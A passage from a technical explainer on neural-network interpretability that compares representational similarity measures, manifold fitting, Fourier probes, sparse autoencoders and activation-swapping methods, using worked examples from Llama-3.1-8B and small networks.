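| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
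| Procrustes distance | 0 | 5 | 9.06 |

The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in the original activations and "car" in the stretched copy. RSA scores the two arrangements as almost unrelated, while CCA scores them as identical.

Which of these is right depends on the question. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued for the permissive view on the grounds that the next layer's weights could undo any invertible linear map, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such a map does affect training. They also pointed out that CCA gives almost any two sets of activations a perfect score when there are more neurons than inputs. That rules it out for seven weekday averages of 4,096 numbers each. CCA also can't distinguish a circle from a long thin ellipse, so it is a poor choice for measuring shape.

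### Fitting a curve

A similarity score doesn't describe the shape itself. To do that, researchers fit a curve or surface to the activations for one concept, called an activation manifold. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit one to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

1. Run the model on 49 questions, one for each starting day and each offset from one to seven, and save the activation at the final position after layer 28.
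2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA. (For the weekdays this step discards nothing, since 49 points vary along at most 48 directions.)
3. Average the activations that share a correct answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both go into the average for Wednesday. This gives seven averages, called centroids.
4. Give each centroid a coordinate. For weekdays and months, this is its angle in the plane of the first two principal components.
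5. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids. A cubic spline is a chain of short cubic curves that join smoothly, with matching direction and curvature. For the weekdays the chain closes into a loop.

Ages and letters have a beginning and an end, so Wurgaft and colleagues use an open curve for them, with each value's place in the order as its coordinate. For two-dimensional concepts, they fit a thin-plate spline, the smooth surface through the centroids that bends least. They used it for a 5-by-5 grid and a 9-by-9 cylinder of arbitrary words, whose layouts the model had to infer from a prompt recording a 2,048-step walk between neighbouring words.

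The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. To compute it, Wurgaft and colleagues divide the coordinate interval between two centroids into 150 equal steps, find the point on the manifold for each step, and add up the straight-line distances between consecutive points. On a surface, their path is straight in the chosen coordinates but may not be the shortest, so the result is an upper bound on the true geodesic distance.

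In an idealised example, the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1. The distance between two days that are m steps apart is 2πm/7 along the arc and 2 sin(πm/7) along the chord, the straight line between them.

| Steps apart | Example | Chord | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, Tuesday | 0.868 | 0.898 |
| 2 | Monday, Wednesday | 1.564 | 1.795 |
| 3 | Monday, Thursday | 1.950 | 2.693 |

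Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is along the circle (arc distance), but only 2.25 times as far in a straight line (chord distance). The two distances still correlate at 0.99 over the 21 pairs of days, so they differ only mildly on a plain circle. The difference grows when a curve folds back towards itself, because points far apart along the curve can then be close together in a straight line.

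Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by correlating each kind of distance between activations with the distance along a similar curve fitted to the model's output probabilities:

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are partly built into the test, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks. Length along an open curve adds up from one value to the next. If neighbouring ages are about equally far apart on both curves, then both lengths grow in proportion to the difference in age, and they will correlate almost perfectly whatever the shapes of the curves. Even 91 random points, joined in order of age, would do well on this test and badly on the straight-line test, as the real ages do. The weekday comparison has the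 further problem that most of its points are interpolated, because the researchers added four points from the fitted curve between every pair of centroids.

### From distances back to a picture

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances and looks for points that have those distances, much as one could redraw a map from a table of mileages. The classical version squares every distance and then computes

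B = −½ J D² J

where D² is the matrix of squared distances and J is a matrix that subtracts the average from each row and column. If the distances came from points in ordinary flat space, B contains the dot products between those points, measured from their centre. The largest eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates.

MDS recovers the original circle from the chord distances of the idealised week. It cannot reproduce the arc distances exactly, because no arrangement of points in flat space has them. In two dimensions, classical MDS again produces a ring, but with radius 1.39 instead of 1. Neighbouring days on this ring are 1.20 apart instead of 0.898, while days three steps apart are 2.71 apart instead of 2.69. An MDS plot of geodesic distances can therefore preserve the order of the points while distorting their spacing.

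One can also run the procedure in the other direction, starting from a guess about the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, give every input a numerical label y and choose a formula d for how far apart two labels should be. For a circle, with labels that run from 0 to 1 over one cycle, the formula is the chord distance:

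d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

For neighbouring weekdays δ is 1/7, which gives 0.868 as before. For a line, d is just δ. For separate clusters, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. The method then finds the linear projection W that brings the projected activations closest to these distances, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. The measure of fit is called stress. It is the sum of squared errors in the distances, on activations that played no part in the fitting, divided by the sum of the squared target distances. Zero is a perfect fit.

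Tiblias and colleagues applied seven such formulas to dates, times of day, durations and similar expressions in several small language models, and found circles, lines and clusters that matched the meaning of the expressions. They warn that stress scores for different shapes are often close together. For example, the idealised week has a stress of zero for the circle formula and only about 0.01 for a formula that counts steps round the cycle. They therefore accept a shape only if its average score is the best and differs significantly from the scores of all the alternatives, although this shows only that it is the best of the seven shapes they tried.

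### Fourier probes

A network can represent a number on several circles at once. On one circle, positions might repeat every 10 numbers, so that 4, 14 and 24 coincide, and on another every 2, so that all even numbers coincide. PCA may mix these circles, while a Fourier probe tests for them one period at a time.

Feucht and colleagues trained such probes on prompts of the form "a+b=", with a and b from 1 to 199. Let h be the activation at the final position and n the sum. For each layer and each period T from 1 to 150, they fitted two linear regressions by least squares:

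w_sin · h + b_sin ≈ sin(2πn/T)

w_cos · h + b_cos ≈ cos(2πn/T)

For n = 14 and T = 10, the angle is 1.4 turns, which is equivalent to 144 degrees, so the targets are 0.588 for the sine and −0.809 for the cosine. If the activations contain this period, plotting the sine probe's output against the cosine probe's should give a circle. At T = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so all the information is in the cosine, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

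The experimenter then compares the periods by R², the share of the variation in the targets that the regression explains. In Llama-3.1-8B, R² was high at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, starting at around layer 15. It was also high for longer periods, but spread out instead of peaking sharply. This is expected because waves with periods of 100 and 101 are hard to tell apart over a few hundred numbers, while those with periods of 10 and 11 soon diverge. Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 from this range partly because they suit a base-10 number system. At layer 18, the probe directions were nearly at right angles to one another, except for the sine and cosine directions for period 20.

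Each regression has 4,097 parameters. The addition task has nearly 40,000 prompts, enough for a fit this large, but the weekday task has only 98, even with offsets of up to 14 days. With so few prompts, the regression could fit almost any target. For weekdays, months and hours, Feucht and colleagues therefore followed Engels and colleagues in reducing the activations to five principal components before fitting the sine and cosine. They call the result a circular probe.

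*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe that learns the frequency, phase and size of each wave, instead of relying on a list of periods fixed in advance. The paper tests the probe on numbers that were absent from its training data.

Some studies use a Fourier transform instead of the regression. They put the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, and look for periods at which the vectors vary unusually strongly. As a precaution, they can first remove any steady trend. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) subtracts a fitted straight line from the model's output scores, which are otherwise biased towards smaller answers.

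*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spike in the transform is weaker evidence than a good probe. In a simple case based on the paper's proof, a network represents each of the numbers 0 to 5 by a single value. If the even numbers get the values 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the odd numbers get 1, 1.1 and 1.2, a threshold at 0.5 separates them, but if the even numbers get 0, 2 and 4 and the odd numbers get 1, 3 and 5, no threshold separates them. In both cases the average value for the odd numbers is 1 higher than for the even numbers, so the spike at period 2 has the same height.

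This happens in trained networks too. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 on a transformer for remainders after division by 2 and 85 after division by 10. It scored at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

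### Sparse autoencoders and curved concepts

All the fitting methods so far require the experimenter to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation into a few active features, needs no labels. It is a small extra network that takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zD

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the strength of every feature, each row of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction, a weighted sum of those directions. Training adjusts W and D to minimise

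‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) is a penalty for using many features at once and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features. An SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with an "expansion factor" of 8 has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 features, of which perhaps 64 are active for a given token.

The idealised week, with its centre at zero and Monday at angle zero, shows what this does to a curve. Four features that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct any point on the circle, but most points need two of them. Tuesday needs 0.62 of "right" and 0.78 of "up", or 1.41 in total. If the SAE instead has seven features, each pointing at one day, Tuesday needs only one, with strength 1. Penalties on the number of active features and on their total strength both favour the seven. The three extra features are a negligible share of the tens of thousands available.

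The SAE therefore has a separate feature for each day of the week, and nothing in it marks these features as parts of one ring. Grouping the features by direction would probably break the ring up, because the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days but −0.90 between days three steps apart.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They say an SAE "captures" a manifold if one small group of features can reconstruct every point on it, and the group has no more features than the flat space around the manifold has dimensions. In "shattering", different features cover different stretches of the manifold, as in the seven-feature week. In "dilution", many redundant features overlap, and no small group covers the whole manifold. They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, including that no two feature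 directions are too similar. But the proof assumes that the active features are chosen ideally, which may not hold for a trained SAE.

They began with artificial data whose underlying shapes they knew. They made 48 shapes, six each of eight types such as circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, placed them in a 128-dimensional space, and added a few at a time to produce each data point. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on this data. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per point, shattering them when fewer were active and diluting them when more were.

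The language-model test used five types of SAE, trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had expansion factors of 8 or 16 and allowed 64, 128 or 256 active features, and the analysis included only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Each manifold was reconstructed by adding features one at a time, choosing whichever helped most at each step. On average across concepts and types of SAE, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. The SAEs preserved the geometry, but none of these settings produced compact capture because the geometry was spread over too many features.

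For example, some features for calendar years responded to the last digit and so activated once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features would have little reason to suspect that the years form a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this splitting also explains why two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve among features.

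To put the pieces back together, they borrow the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two features. J is positive if two features tend to be active together and strongly negative if they exclude each other. Monday and Tuesday features exclude each other at any one token, so a strongly negative J is a sign that they belong together. Features for unrelated concepts should have a J near zero.

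Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely two features are related, using the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between feature directions failed to separate them. The test was small, using only nine features, which the researchers had selected using labels.

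Without labels, the Ising method found groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias in one SAE. It also found an unanticipated group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

### Practical limits

Fitting a curve usually requires knowing the order of the values. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order for ages and letters, and the full layout for the grid and the cylinder. The order of the seven weekdays can be checked, because there are only 360 different closed loops through seven points. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop through their weekday centroids follows the calendar, which would be unlikely if the centroids were scattered at random. With 91 ages there are far too many orders to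 try, and for a concept such as sycophancy nobody knows the right order.

Whether a study finds a shape can depend on which layer it examines. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. Feucht and colleagues found a ring for the answer at the final position only from about layers 22 to 25 onwards. If Wurgaft and colleagues had chosen layer 18, they might have reported no ring.

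Averaging can make a shape look much cleaner than the individual activations behind it. Gupta and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the final word of nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday. An activation was typically 0.65 times the radius of the ring of day centroids away from its own day's centroid, while neighbouring centroids were 0.90 times the radius apart. Two mentions of Monday in different texts were therefore typically about as far apart as the centroids for Monday and Tuesday.

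Most of that scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted the whole ring without rotating it. The researchers showed this by swapping each of the other six weekdays into every excerpt and subtracting the average activation across the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven tight clusters. The ring is real, but its position in activation space depends on the context, so a curve fitted to one set of prompts may lie in the wrong place for another.

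The most serious limit is the small number of points. A spline through seven centroids is a guess everywhere between them, and nothing guarantees that an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday means anything. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The hope is reasonable for concepts such as temperature and colour, which have intermediate values, but days of the week have no obvious ones.

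Gupta and colleagues tested two candidates. The first was the time of day, since the activation for late Monday might lie closer to Tuesday's. Stating a time shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

The other candidate was uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, rather than falling between them as an even split might on a continuous ring. They also moved inwards, with an average radius 21–27% smaller than for prompts that expressed no uncertainty. A curve that runs only round the ring has no coordinate for this change in radius.

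## Why similar shapes need not mean similar computations

Two networks can give the same answer to every input while arranging their activations quite differently, and they can also give different answers while arranging their activations identically. Both are possible even in two-layer linear networks.

### A worked example

Suppose that a network multiplies an input x by a matrix W1 to get its hidden activation, and multiplies that by W2 to get its output:

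h = W1x

y = W2W1x

For any invertible matrix A,

W2W1 = (W2A⁻¹)(AW1)

For any invertible matrix A, a two-layer linear network with weights W1 and W2 gives the same output on every input as a second network with weights AW1 and W2A⁻¹. The hidden activation is h in the first network and Ah in the second, so the distances between activations change if A stretches some directions more than others.

For example, writing each matrix with a semicolon between its rows, let

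W1 = [1 0; 0 1], W2 = [1 1; 0 1], A = [4 0; 0 1]

The new weights are AW1 = [4 0; 0 1] and W2A⁻¹ = [0.25 1; 0 1], and their product is still [1 1; 0 1]. The table shows what happens to three inputs, p = (0, 0), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2). Its last column uses the original W1 with W2 = [1 0; 0 0].

| | Original | Stretched hidden layer | New second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden distance, p to q | 1 | 4 | 1 |
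| Hidden distance, p to r | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden distance, q to r | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Output for p | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output for q | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for r | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The nearest neighbour of p is q in the original network and r in the stretched one. RSA with straight-line distances gives the two hidden layers a correlation of −0.16, although the networks behave identically.

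The last column shows the opposite case. The hidden layer hasn't changed, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score. But the network now gives p and r the same output, because its second layer ignores the second hidden coordinate. A plot of the activations still shows p and r two units apart. Similarly, one can find a circle in Llama-3.1-8B that its month arithmetic doesn't use, as a later section discusses.

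### When the task fixes the shape

For two-layer linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, ICML 2025) shows the full extent of this freedom by describing every set of weights that reaches the lowest possible error on the training data. The result holds for any training data, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output.

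They sort these solutions into four classes. Below, X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class | What it minimises besides the error | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W2W1‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed by the training data |
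| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues call the representations in the first two classes task-agnostic and those in the last two task-specific. Task-specific activations can rotate or reflect as a whole, but the distances between them can't change. In the 2×2 example, the squared weights add up to 5 in the original network and 19.06 in the stretched one. The lowest possible total is 4.47, and every network that reaches it has the same distances between hidden activations.

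The geometry of the hidden layer doesn't determine the network's outputs. If we rotate every target output by the same angle, the second layer can apply that rotation without changing the distances between hidden representations.

The researchers used a task with 16 items to show how arbitrary a task-agnostic representation can be. Each item, such as a pea, belongs to several categories in a hierarchy (alive, plant, vegetable). They found weights that solve the task perfectly but produce hidden activations that form a picture of an elephant when plotted. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy have similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between activations reflect both the hierarchy and how the inputs happen to be encoded.

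They also took networks on random walks through the solutions to a small regression task and compared the hidden layers along the way. For task-agnostic solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. For task-specific solutions, the scores were stable, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function. How well one hidden layer could linearly predict another depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions, and only slightly on whether their functions matched. A linear decoder trained at the start of a walk soon stopped working, although the network's output never changed.

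If so many shapes are possible, it is odd that trained networks often end up with sensible ones. Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might explain this. Good performance on new data doesn't help, because it depends only on the product W2W1 and not on how the product is split between the layers. The same goes for robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights is different. If E1 and E2 are small random errors in the two weight matrices, the output becomes

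(W2 + E2)(W1 + E1)x = W2W1x + W2E1x + E2W1x + E2E1x

The second term on the right grows with the second-layer weights, the third grows with the hidden activation W1x, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The expected error therefore stays low only if both the second-layer weights and the hidden activations are small. With suitably scaled noise, this is exactly the condition for a minimum representation-norm solution, so robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to be task-specific.

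Nobody has fully described the solutions for non-linear networks, so the evidence there comes from simulations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and starting from small random weights gave it a task-specific representation. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

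In a further test, they changed the trained network in four ways that leave its output on the training data exactly the same:

- They multiplied a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divided its outgoing weights by it.
- They added neurons with random incoming weights and no effect on the output.
- They duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights.
- They changed input weights that the training images never use.

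With noise in the weights, the first three kinds of altered network lost accuracy faster than the original, although the loss was smaller with duplicated neurons because their errors partly averaged out. With noise in the inputs, only the fourth kind did worse than the original. This agrees with the linear theory.

The researchers had to push the networks into the elephant shapes, so these examples show what is possible rather than what is typical. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may well favour small weights, and therefore task-specific representations. But differences in geometry also arise without such pushing. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. In that work, networks with different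 architectures solved the same task with similar algorithms but had different representational geometry.

### Simple features take up more room

The visible shape of an ordinary trained network's representations can also reflect only part of what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained.

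In a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who relied on the plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

The network did use both features. For each one, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activation when the feature is present and when it is absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, except when the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answer took a much smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected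 if the activations for the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterward. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four input digits, the gap vanished.

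Other details of training also affect how much variance a feature explains. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that output the values of several features one after another, the earlier features generally explained more variance near the output.

The bias doesn't always favour the simple feature, so it has no standard correction. Among networks trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add each layer's output to a running total much as transformers do, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it most slowly. In the digit task, combining Adam, a common optimiser, with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) gave the hard feature a slight advantage.

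This can mislead comparisons between networks. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard ones. RSA is meant to reveal which networks do the same thing, and here it failed to, although there were only five networks for each combination of features.

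A related problem is superposition, where a network encodes several features in overlapping sets of neurons. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Longon and colleagues showing that superposition can distort standard similarity scores unless researchers first separate the features.

### What a high similarity score does imply

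Similarity scores can still be informative. Harvey and colleagues show that several of them measure how closely two networks match in what a linear decoder can read from their activations.

Suppose that we want to read off some number for each input, such as 1 for a noun and 0 for anything else. Let z be the list of these target numbers, and let X now be one network's activation matrix, as in the formula for CKA. The best linear readout, with a penalty on large weights, gives predictions proportional to XXᵀz. For a second network with activations Y, they are proportional to YYᵀz. The dot product of the two sets of predictions measures how well the networks agree about z. If we average it over random targets, we get a multiple of

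trace(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

which is the numerator of linear CKA. To get CKA exactly, we compute the same average for each network with itself, multiply those two averages together, and divide by the square root of the product. If we penalise large predictions instead of large weights, the same procedure gives a version of CCA that averages the squared correlations.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that if two sets of activations have a small Procrustes distance, their best readouts are close on average. The converse holds only when the activations vary mainly along a few dimensions.

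The catch is that CKA averages over every possible target, including many that have nothing to do with the task, and gives more weight to targets that line up with high-variance directions. Imagine a network that represents two independent features, with ten times as much variance for the easy one, which is roughly the ratio that Lampinen and colleagues found. A second network represents only the easy feature. Ignoring all other variance, the CKA between them is

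10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995

even though nobody could decode the hard feature from the second network at all. A researcher who cares about one particular feature would do better to compare the readouts for that feature, which Harvey and colleagues suggest as a possible use of their framework.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. It calls two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does, and representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input. Representational similarity therefore guarantees functional similarity for every task whose correct answer depends only on the input. The reverse isn't true, because two networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details.

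In practice, researchers have to specify which decoders are allowed, because the next layer may be unable to use information that only a very complicated decoder could extract. The guarantee still holds if, for example, affine maps (matrix multiplication plus a constant) can convert each representation into the other without error.

Almudévar and Ortega compared representational and functional similarity across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by "stitching" networks together. They trained a simple map from one network's activations to another's, fed the result into the second network's remaining layers, and divided the resulting accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy. They scored representational similarity by how much of each representation's variance a simple map could reconstruct from the other, taking the worse of the two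 directions. As this score approached 1, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. But stitching often worked well at low scores too. They tested no transformers or language models, and only compared networks of the same general type.

Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee covers the information available to later layers, but not what those layers do with it. It is therefore consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that the same representation can support different functions, where "function" means the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. In the worked example, the original network and the one with the new second layer have identical hidden activations, so any answer that can be decoded from one can be decoded from the other. Their outputs still differ because their second layers use different parts of those activations.

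It also requires a nearly perfect match, and even a high score may not be close enough. In the two-feature example, their score would be 0.91, because the missing feature accounts for only one eleventh of the variance. Yet stitching would fail completely on any task that depends on that feature.

### Swapping activations between networks

A more direct test is to put one network's activations into the other and observe the effect. Stitching does this through a trained map, but it can be too lenient. The map replaces the whole activation and is usually trained in one direction, so it can rely on information that the first network encodes but does not use. For example, a map from the worked network with the new second layer could read the second hidden coordinate, which has no effect on that network's own output. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) also cites a study that successfully stitched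 together networks trained on notably different tasks.

Grant's method, model alignment search (MAS), combines stitching with distributed alignment search. Each network gets its own trained matrix, Q, which rotates and rescales its activations so that the information relevant to behaviour ends up in the first k coordinates. For networks A and B with activations of the same size, a swap goes like this:

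1. Run A on one input and B on another, and save the activations h_A and h_B.
2. Compute Q_A h_A and Q_B h_B.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of B's result with A's, and leave the rest alone.
4. Undo B's rotation and rescaling, put the result back into B, and let B finish its run.
5. Check whether B now behaves as A would have done from that point.

In one formula, B's new activation is

h = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

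where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training covers swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The within-network swaps discourage the matrices from using irrelevant information. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new examples in whichever direction does worst.

Grant mostly tested the method on small networks trained to count. Each network received between 1 and 20 objects followed by a signal, and had to produce one response token per object. Some were GRUs (recurrent networks that carry a single hidden vector from one step to the next) and others were two-layer transformers. All were more than 99.99% accurate.

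When two GRUs differed only in their random starting weights, swaps worked well for both the hidden vectors and the embeddings (the vectors for the input tokens). However, the embeddings had a low RSA score, partly because the distances were ranked before being correlated. With an ordinary correlation, the score was close to its maximum.

CKA and RSA indicated more similarity between the hidden vectors of a GRU and a transformer than the swaps did, since swapping the vectors mostly failed to transfer the count. Earlier research explains why. A GRU must carry the count in its hidden vector, while these transformers recompute it at every step from the earlier tokens, so changing a transformer's hidden vector at one position doesn't change the count it uses later. Both networks represent the number of objects, but their vectors play different roles in the computation, and measures that compare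 only activations generally can't detect this difference.

MAS also found differences between GRUs trained on different counting tasks. One group reproduced the count, another gave its remainder after division by 4, and a third rounded it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable in each, but the variables didn't transfer fully from one group to another. Grant also fine-tuned copies of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, some on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two copies trained on toxic text than between mixed pairs, but two copies trained on non-toxic text showed no significant advantage over mixed pairs.

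Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use interventions to test whether two networks follow the same algorithm, without having to say what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether each variant's activations are closer, under linear maps, to those of the network it came from or to those of the other network. The "congruity" score is 0 if the variants are always closer to the network they came from, and 1 if they are closer to each network half the time. This partly deals with the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe, because the variants show how much the geometry can change while the algorithm stays the same.

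Sun and Toneva checked the score against known answers by writing six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

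Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models within each family use a consistent set of components for this task, but that the set differs between families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The method also relied on the earlier studies to identify which components were safe to alter, so a new task would require that causal work first.

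## The case for combining the two methods

Causal abstraction and representational geometry can each make up for the other's weakness. The case for combining them has four premises:

1. A successful interchange intervention is weak evidence unless something limits the choice of alignment map.
2. A shape in the activations is weak evidence about a computation unless interventions show that the network uses the shape.
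3. Fitting a simple shape to natural activations limits the choice of alignment map.
4. Intervening along that shape shows whether the network uses it.

In a short passage of their paper, Wurgaft and colleagues propose combining the two methods. The four premises are a reconstruction of the reasoning behind this proposal, and some are better supported than others.

### Why the alignment map needs limits

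An alignment map can itself perform computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show this with two small circuits for hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of shapes.

- One circuit works out whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2). Its answer is whether B1 equals B2.
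- The other works out whether the first pair matches (D1), computes the final answer directly from all four shapes (D2), and outputs D2.

The D circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but an experimenter can define B2 as "D1 equals D2", which always has the right value. Under that map, the D circuit realises the B circuit. However, simple interventions on the B circuit then require strange changes to the D circuit. To set B1 to true, the experimenter has to fix D1 at true and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it depends only on the second pair.

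Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about the extreme case, where the map can be any one-to-one function. Under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then realises every algorithm for that task.

They don't regard the theorem as fatal, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network. But such a map probably won't predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a language model that decides whether a price lies between two numbers might receive prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If the model handles both currencies with the same algorithm, a variable that researchers located using one currency should also be present for the other. Huang and colleagues, whom they cite, found that variables located with linear maps did help to predict how models would behave on such variants.

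One objection to combining the methods is that linear maps may already be restrictive enough. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Even the weekday ring lies in a plane, which distributed alignment search can find. However, one of the studies below shows that some smaller networks do store variables non-linearly. The plane also contains many points that stand for no weekday, such as the centre of the ring, so finding it doesn't show which of its points are meaningful.

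### Why a shape needs an intervention

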